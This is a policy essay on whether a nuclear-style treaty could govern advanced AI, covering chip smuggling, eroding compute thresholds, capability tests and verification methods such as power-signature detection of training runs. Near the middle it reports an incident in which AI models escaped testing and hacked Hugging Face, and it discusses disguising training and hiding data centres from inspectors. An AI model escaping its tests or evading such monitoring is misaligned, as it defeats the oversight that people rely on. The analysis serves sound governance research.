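A nuclear-armed country with many chips would be even harder to deal with if it stayed outside the treaty, because members could not safely attack it. They might offer it an exemption like India's, with inspectors in its civilian data centres but not its military ones. That could be a sensible bargain for preventing misuse. It would protect less well against loss of control, because a government would be most likely to build a superintelligence in secret in the military data centres, which would go uninspected.

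## Does AI spread too fast for a nonproliferation treaty?

Treaty members can deal with a holdout only if they have enough time, which depends on how quickly the means of building advanced AI spread. Horowitz and Kahn argued in June 2025 that those means spread too quickly for nuclear-style controls to contain.

### An export cartel without plutonium

Their argument has five steps:

1. The nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel. Its members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons.
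2. A cartel works only if its members control an input that nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce enough to qualify.
3. AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already get them past tight controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.
4. Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.
5. A trained model is software, so people can copy it indefinitely, and companies profit from making it widely available.

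Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can buy time before competitors catch up, but cannot keep a technology like AI from spreading. They add that if ever-larger training runs stop producing breakthroughs, as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever worries they might, chips may not limit the best models for long.

The second step sets a standard that nuclear suppliers never met. Their controls slowed weapons programmes but did not stop smugglers like Abdul Qadeer Khan. An AI treaty could also be useful by slowing the spread of AI, but how much it could do so differs for chips, training methods, the weights of closed models and open-weight models.

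### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The evidence of smuggling is much stronger than it was when Horowitz and Kahn wrote. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. His main example is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that China has legally imported about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips since Washington allowed those sales in December 2025.

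Trade records are also consistent with large-scale chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, but this gap is very large. Customs officers have caught little of the trade by comparison. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the sender had falsely declared the servers as electrical components. That shipment was worth about 0.4 percent of the gap.

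*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest estimate of chip smuggling, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies offering restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in Russia. None of these sources can measure smuggling directly, but they use different kinds of evidence and all suggest that it is large.

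Grunewald's estimate of almost half includes rented chips, which Chinese companies could generally use legally until the American rule of November 2026. A treaty could restrict renting fairly easily, because the chips sit in data centres that members could inspect. Smuggling is harder to stop and will probably grow with the industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If smugglers keep diverting the same share, smuggled computing power will grow just as fast.

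The prediction that China will learn to make its own chips looks much weaker, at least for this decade. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. The main obstacle is that China cannot buy the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and it probably won't be able to make its own until after 2030.

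This suggests that chipmaking equipment is a better candidate than chips for an excludable input. Chips can be smuggled in a suitcase, while the most advanced lithography machines are about the size of a bus, come from one company and need regular servicing.

But a country can be far behind in total computing power and still have enough to train a dangerous model. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, but at the rate MIRI assumes for an H100, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not initially find could do the same in just over three weeks, if each matched an H100.

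A supplier agreement could therefore keep China from matching the largest American clusters but still leave it able to exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Belfield's plan. It would work better against most other countries, which have no equivalent of Huawei and no smuggling trade on this scale.

### Why a fixed threshold erodes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a newer estimate of about six. They placed the results of many tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been evaluated on the same tests.

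Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's would. The compute needed has to fall by a factor of 100 before a developer can reach the capability without breaking the ban. If it falls threefold each year, this takes about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3), and if it falls sixfold each year, 2.6 years.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold decline | FLOP needed, sixfold decline |
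|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Under MIRI's agreement, the developer would still need approval until training the model took less than 10²² FLOP. That would take about 8.4 years at the threefold rate and 5.1 years at the sixfold rate. After that, anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could train the model in about a week. Belfield's plan starts regulating at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model would no longer be covered almost immediately.

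Something like this has already happened to the 10²⁶ threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A regulator using this threshold, which governments were converging on in 2024, would have missed most of Anthropic's new models in 2026.

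Even on Kaplan's figures, chips still matter. At the rate MIRI assumes, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about four months, and at 2025 prices those chips would cost roughly $300 million. That is too much for a terrorist group or a university, though many governments could afford it. Developers also need chips for experiments before the final run, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The chip controls would therefore restrain small groups for some time after they stopped restraining determined states.

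Treaty members could hold the permitted capability steady by lowering the threshold every year, by two-thirds at the threefold rate or by five-sixths at the sixfold rate. They would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 within three years and to the level of an ordinary personal computer in under five. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers and considers it morally undesirable to try.

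Sudden advances would be worse, because members would have no time to adjust. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would erode less, because it would still cover a model that reached the same loss with less computing power. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay within the limit and then make the model much more capable in the second stage.

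### Could research limits slow the decline?

The threefold and sixfold rates apply when companies spend heavily on finding better methods, usually with no legal limits on the research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects a ban like MIRI's to cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative.

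If research effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold decline in the example would take 42 years instead of 4.2 at the threefold rate, or 26 years instead of 2.6 at the sixfold rate. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the remaining researchers would presumably pursue the most promising ideas first. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the progress, the decline would take about 13 years or 8 years at those rates. Even the shorter delay would be a large gain over having no research limits.

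Small experiments are one threat to this plan. Scher cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important methods have benefits that depend on the scale of training. Researchers working in secret could therefore find many promising ideas but would need bigger, more visible clusters to learn which ones work at larger scales.

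Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. An AI system is much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists, so a ban that deterred people might do much less to slow progress.

A treaty that lets its leading members keep developing AI also can't limit research. Under the chip plans of Belfield and O'Keefe, American companies would keep improving their methods at full speed. Some of those methods would reach other countries through published papers and departing employees, making the thresholds less effective for everyone.

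### Copying a finished model

A state that cannot train a model may be able to copy one. If the model is closed, someone has to steal the weights, and a treaty can make that harder by requiring better security. A developer can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation and doesn't require the better model's weights. Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, says Chinese companies have relied on American technology in three ways, through distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips. Washington and the American companies moved to block all three in November 2026. Parekh guesses that this could widen the US lead from between three and six months to nine, which would be a modest gain.

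Openly released models spread more simply because no one has to steal them. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software let people run compressed versions on their own computers. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Such changes take so little computing power that a rule based on training compute would not cover them.

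Capable models are also becoming much cheaper to run. Roodman (2026) calculates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell far faster than that average, dropping 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent.

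These figures are for the cost of using models, which is separate from the falling cost of training them. Gomes notes that a country able to run someone else's model cheaply has not gained the ability to train its own. The 13-fold decline therefore does not weaken a training threshold, but it does increase the number of people who could afford to misuse a dangerous model once its weights were public.

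On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Horowitz and Kahn argue that open models could also make a treaty that offers chips as a reward less appealing. If open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments have less reason to want export-controlled chips.

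Still, open release may be the easiest form of spread to prevent. Only companies with thousands of chips can train models near the frontier, and each company decides whether to publish its weights. Horowitz and Kahn are right that companies have commercial reasons to spread their models, but a government can overrule the companies, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. A treaty would need China's participation because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and developers would keep releasing models that nobody can recall while countries negotiated.

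### What is a delay worth?

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that if export controls can only delay the spread of AI, a country might use the time to extend its technological lead or win more of the market. A treaty's members could instead use it to work on safety, and whether the delay was long enough would depend on the danger they were preparing for.

A delay of a few months can help against cyberattacks, because companies could use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers could download a model of similar ability. MIRI warns that attackers may still move faster than defenders can repair everything, and that defence against some threats, such as biological weapons, may never be practical.

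It is not yet clear whether the current lag is long enough. Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and detected no rise in the share experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. But with a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models with similar cyber abilities would appear only around the end of the year, so the polls came too early to measure what happens when anyone can download such a model.

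A delay of several years would require chip controls, and estimates of Huawei's output suggest that controls on chipmaking equipment could hold until about 2030. Smuggling and better AI methods would both reduce the benefit. In the worked example, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP without research limits would delay the dangerous capability by 2.6 to 4.2 years. That could be long enough to stockpile protective equipment against an engineered disease. It is far shorter than the decades MIRI thinks superintelligence might require, though MIRI accepts that even a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race.

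## Can forbidden AI be told apart from permitted AI?

Members of an AI treaty can use a delay only if they agree on what they are delaying. The NPT's bargain raised the same problem, because suppliers could safely share peaceful nuclear technology only if they could tell civilian programmes from military ones.

### How uranium supplied a line

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) puts the level needed for weapons at more than 90 percent. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level of a sample, and even traces of bomb material can expose a secret programme.

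The line between permitted and forbidden uranium is imperfect because the same centrifuges make both reactor fuel and weapons material. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. If none of it were lost, enriching the uranium to 5 percent would mean removing about 860 kilograms of other material, and going from there to 90 percent would mean removing only about 130 kilograms more. Most of the work therefore comes early. The shares below follow from the standard formula for separation work, assuming a plant that leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste and reuses the leftovers from later stages.

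| Enrichment | Typical use | Share of the work needed to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | None |
| 5 percent | Power reactors | 78 percent |
| 20 percent | Some research reactors | 92 percent |
| 90 percent | Weapons | 100 percent |

A state with a large enough stock of ordinary reactor fuel has thus done more than three-quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking the NPT. Even so, most countries with nuclear power have no nuclear weapons. CNAS (2024) counts 32 countries with nuclear power plants and nine with nuclear weapons, so at least 23 have only the plants. Many of them buy their fuel abroad and own no centrifuges.

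### Why AI has no obvious line

Horowitz and Kahn object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might having more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate degrees the way they regulate weapons. That comparison probably understates the danger, since one model can help thousands of people at once, while a PhD takes several years to train one person.

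They also argue that nuclear weapons have binary strategic value, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI instead rises continuously with performance, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity. Any limit on AI would therefore fall between two models of nearly equal strategic value.

The contrast is less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as evidence of how much a first bomb matters. But Iran had no bomb, and the attackers were worried about how close it had come to one, which is a matter of degree. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence might have binary value if it gave its builder a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

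The lack of a line between permitted and forbidden AI is a particular problem for a bargain like the NPT's. A supplier can offer peaceful technology in exchange for restraint only if it can withhold the dangerous kind, and Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. For example, a model that is good at chemistry can help make both medicines and poisons.

The prospect of profit would make any line between forbidden and permitted AI harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons have no commercial market, so only governments, and perhaps terrorists, have a reason to build them. Some sceptics point out that companies with no wish to harm anyone are pursuing the most capable AI because they expect huge profits. These companies could lobby against a ban or look for ways around it. They might also build a forbidden system by accident while improving an ordinary product,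 which does not happen with nuclear weapons.

Governments also have mixed motives. McNamara notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) that states control their own nuclear weapons, while the US military relies heavily on private companies for new technology. Strict safety rules could slow those companies and cause the United States to lose its lead.

Supporters of a ban reply that forbidden AI would be much less profitable, because nobody could sell it openly. That should restrain large companies with shareholders and known data centres, but would have less effect on a company whose government wanted it to succeed.

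A state that enriches uranium to 90 percent invites suspicion because electricity companies have no use for uranium that enriched. AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to train the most capable models they can, so training one reveals little about a company's intentions.

Governments also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about the dangers of nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that there was already remarkable agreement among the main governments that frontier AI could threaten national security. He accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus, and expected tests of new models to provide evidence.

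Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked the website Hugging Face in 2026. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical. Even governments that agree AI is dangerous could disagree about where the danger starts. One that feared engineered diseases would want to restrict AI's biological skills, while one that feared losing control of AI would want to limit its general ability.

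### A limit on training compute

Like MIRI, Belfield would prefer to regulate capabilities but settles for compute as a proxy. One of his reasons is that someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer knew what it could do. A high threshold also exempts small projects. Belfield expected only a few companies to exceed it, each once or twice a year.

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would wrongly permit some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, because Anthropic trained them with less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods have since become about three times as efficient, an equally capable model would now take about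 10²⁶. On those guesses, the limit would barely cover such a model, and one more improvement in methods would put it below the limit.

MIRI's much lower ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has the opposite problem, because it would forbid some models that add almost nothing to the danger. For example, a company could not train a new equivalent of DeepSeek's V3, even though anyone could go on using V3 itself.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability because developers can track it during training. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. This would tie the limit to progress in safety, which a fixed FLOP threshold cannot do. But the limit would miss abilities that a model gains in later training.

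### A limit on tested capabilities

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Pacing would therefore require someone to specify that level and test whether AIs exceed it.

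The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

A model that doubled the number of people able to make a weapon could pass a small trial of this kind. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed on their own and 20 percent succeed with the model. With 20 people in each group, the testers would expect two successes without the model and four with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of significance.

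Capability tests can also forbid useful models. A limit on hacking ability would rule out a model that a bank wanted to use to find security holes in its own network, because finding a hole takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to break in.

Testing may also be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that could speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure. These are the abilities that most concern people who fear AI will start improving itself without human oversight.

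### Lists of approved uses and methods

A treaty could instead list what people may do with AI and how they may train it, and MIRI's agreement does some of both.

A list of uses would wrongly permit a drug-discovery model that could also design a toxin. Belfield expects government institutes to test such biological design tools, which would mean returning to a capability test. A list of methods would wrongly keep a hospital from training a diagnostic model with a new technique that made the model's mistakes easier to trace, at least until officials approved the technique.

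Lawmakers also struggle to foresee what a list should contain. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a narrower one, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had opposed the narrower law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

Companies would also have reasons to relabel their work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of a company's computing power to 20 percent. The company could continue more of this research by describing some of it as safety work or customer service. Dean and Larsen propose a way to separate capabilities research from other research, but they expect strong pressure to exploit loopholes.

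### Does the line have to be exact?

Supporters of a ban accept that any number they choose will be partly arbitrary, but they argue that the law needs a clear limit more than a perfect one. The nuclear precedent supports them, because governments have organised controls around 20 percent uranium enrichment for decades, even though nothing changes abruptly at that level.

The 20 percent line is useful partly because it leaves a margin below weapons grade. An AI treaty could leave a similar margin by setting its limit low, but it would then forbid more harmless models. Forbidding hundreds of useful systems might be reasonable if wrongly permitting one could kill everyone, but it probably isn't if the worst likely result is a serious cyberattack.

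Supporters also say that a ban aimed only at superintelligence would leave most uses of AI alone. This is largely true of today's uses, since people could keep the models they have. But the ban has to identify forbidden models by a proxy such as compute, which covers ordinary models too. People would also lose more each year, because the models companies were barred from training would have become more useful.

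Belfield responds to the objection that AI is only software and so cannot be contained. He accepts that a finished model is intangible, but training one takes huge amounts of equipment and energy. He compares training to enriching uranium in centrifuges. In both cases a large plant uses a scarce input to make something more powerful, and regulators can monitor the plant while it runs. FLOP has a close counterpart in separation work, which measures the effort needed to reach the enrichment percentages in the uranium table.

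The comparison is a good argument for monitoring training, but it does not show where to set the limit. The FLOP needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas physics fixes the separation work needed for a kilogram of bomb material. There is also no reliable way to determine a model's abilities from its weights, as an inspector can determine the enrichment of uranium from a sample.

### Which proposals suffer most

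The objection is strongest against proposals that promise peaceful AI in return for restraint, such as O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and the conditional access that Klein and Patrick considered. A nuclear supplier can deliver reactor fuel without handing over its centrifuges, but a recipient that gets the weights of a general-purpose model can also put the model to dangerous uses. Running the model on the supplier's own servers helps, because the supplier can refuse particular requests, but the recipient then remains dependent on the supplier. The chip sales that Belfield proposes have a similar weakness, since the chips that run a hospital's model can also train a forbidden one.

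The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is nearly as vulnerable to this problem, because it would stop development only if a test detected the danger, and the test could miss it. MIRI's ban depends less on telling safe models from dangerous ones, because it would forbid both above a low limit. But it would also face the strongest commercial resistance.

The difficulty of telling forbidden AI from permitted AI matters least for an inspectorate of the kind OpenAI's founders proposed. If crossing a threshold leads to an audit instead of a ban, a developer whose harmless model crosses it loses some time and money. Governments could therefore set the threshold low and adjust it as they learned more.

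## Could compliance be verified?

Each member of any AI treaty would want evidence that the others were complying. Under a ban like MIRI's, inspectors would have to establish where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. The agreements that Belfield and O'Keefe propose would not limit research, so inspectors could concentrate on chips and models.

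### Finding the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that verification start with declarations. Each government would give the agreement's technical body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s and update it every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

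A government that wanted to cheat would leave its secret clusters off the register. Declarations still help, because a cheating government has to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. According to the shipping documents, the barite was for acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor.

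New chips are the easiest to track. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to its installation in a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors could recognise AI chips by features such as large high-bandwidth memory, so monitoring need not interfere much with the production of phone chips at the same factories.

Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Within its own borders, a government could search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, pay owners to hand over chips and run sting operations against smugglers. Other countries would also want to check that it had searched honestly. MIRI rates how useful different kinds of evidence would be to them:

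| Evidence | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | High | Some | None | None |
| Electricity use | High | None | None | None |
| Sales records | High | High | High | High |
| Black-market monitoring | High | High | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High |
| Physical inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some |

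An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a cluster of 10,000 needs at least 7 megawatts, and more for cooling. Satellites can see the substations and power lines that such a site requires. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary building can supply. Other countries would depend on paperwork and on people willing to disclose them to find clusters this small.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of verification proposals and concludes that, as smaller clusters become dangerous, finding hidden chips is the first task to become infeasible. It reports that the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, identified data centres holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI also traced 78 percent of the chips to the companies that own them.

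Intelligence agencies could do better, but even a very good inventory might not be enough. If governments accounted for 99 percent of those chips, about 200,000 would still be missing. If each were as fast as an H100 and they all ran together, they could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. If production tracking worked, though, inspectors would have to find each country's hidden chips only once, when that country joined the treaty.

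A member with credible evidence of a secret site could request a challenge inspection. If the United States and China both approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials from another member could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows inspections at short notice, but Scher reports that no member has ever used that right.

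### Checking what the chips are doing

MIRI's agreement lets people run existing models (inference) but restricts training. Inspectors in a declared data centre would therefore need to tell the two apart. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, require the operator to declare each job, and rerun some jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also make the operator slow the connections between chips, which would prevent large training runs but still allow inference.

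If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared sites manageable partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But a shutdown would also stop the ordinary AI services running there, so governments have good reason to want better verification methods.

Separating training from inference will not be enough once models can do AI research themselves, which Scher expects by the time an agreement takes effect. MIRI wrote in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously help anyone build superintelligence, but warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, as models improved. To catch a model doing forbidden research, inspectors would need to know what users asked and how the model answered. Software could screen these exchanges, but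 users might disguise their requests, and the operator would have to prove that the software screened everything.

### Looking for forbidden research

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established AI company, and a small group of academics. He lists 28 ways to verify research limits and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. MIRI's agreement would cancel any contract that stopped people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

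Whistleblowing and interviews suit the monitoring of AI research because few people can do the most advanced work. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview many of these researchers and investigate if several well-known ones left their jobs without explanation.

Inside a known company, software could review code and experiment logs and alert human inspectors only to possible violations. Scher also proposes checking training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. If a secret group invented a method and then needed a large monitored cluster to use it, inspectors would see the unfamiliar method and know that someone had broken the rules. This check would not catch a group with its own large, secret data centre.

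Secret data centres are the hardest problem on Scher's list. Automation would make it worse, because a project that relies on AI systems needs mostly chips and has to recruit fewer human researchers who might talk. Scher is uncertain how easy limits on research would be to verify, and warns that governments could misuse verification powers for surveillance and political repression.

### What is ready in late 2026

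Governments already use satellite images, intelligence agencies, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites, and the United States stations full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants. An AI treaty could use all these methods without waiting for new technology.

Researchers have tested some ways of detecting AI training from its electricity use. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026)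 also uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200.

Inspectors would more likely have a meter on the supply to a whole rack or building, where the signal is harder to pick out. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter, and in five-minute readings it detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With 288 readings a day, an inspector who acted on every alarm would face about three false ones a day at each data centre.

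Using a full day's readings cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent. The meter still detected at least 87 percent of training runs when they were disguised with the best method the researchers found, which also made training much more expensive. The results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them in a real data centre with many chips, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

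Other methods are still designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a system in which developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors can replay parts of the run and check that it matches the declaration. Another design adds a security processor that records what each AI chip does and erases its secret keys if someone opens it. A third, which has no prototype, would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start. In late 2025, MIRI thought chip-based monitoring that could withstand covert tampering by a government was probably two to five years away.

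### How nuclear inspections developed

Nuclear inspections took a long time to become effective. In the 1960s the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors. They later expanded to all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and in the 1990s to undeclared ones. The first arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The two countries accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range missiles in 1991.

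The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapons-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. They are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Baker suggests that the best nuclear inspection systems work well because they are thorough. For example, inspectors combine several kinds of measurement so that one failure does not ruin the check. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion. No country is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the NPT's standard safeguards.

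The most serious failure of IAEA safeguards was in Iraq. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to those the IAEA inspected. The designers of the safeguards had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites, but in this case the agencies did not. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then realised that its agreements already allowed it to do more, such as test for traces of nuclear material, and it began to use those powers before negotiating the stricter Additional Protocol.

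After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors received much broader powers in Iraq, but the government obstructed them until the inspections stopped in 1998. Some sceptics of an AI treaty think the demands were so intrusive that Saddam Hussein refused to comply even though he no longer had an active nuclear programme. His refusal made it easier to believe that he still had one. An AI treaty could have the same problem, because a government that kept inspectors out of a military data centre might be hiding forbidden training or merely protecting its intelligence work.

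Baker infers from this history that AI verification needs two kinds of preparation. Engineers have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments have to set up a limited inspection system early, with enough legal authority to expand it quickly when they see the need. If both are done, Baker expects the main foreseeable difficulties to be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have overcome. Inspections might cost no more than the IAEA's, whose verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

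This conclusion applies only to rules on very large training runs that use specialised chips in data centres. It does not extend to clusters of 16 chips or to limits on research. The IAEA had about three decades to learn from its mistakes, and Iraq still had no bomb when inspectors discovered how much they had missed. If a secret AI project produced a superintelligence, there might be no chance to improve the inspections afterwards.

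### Secrets and hidden sites

Sceptics argue that inspecting a data centre would expose far more than inspecting a civilian reactor, which reveals few military secrets. A data centre may hold intelligence files, customers' records and a company's most valuable code. The sceptics doubt that the United States would admit Chinese inspectors to the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, or that China would accept an assurance that the agency was using it only for spying.

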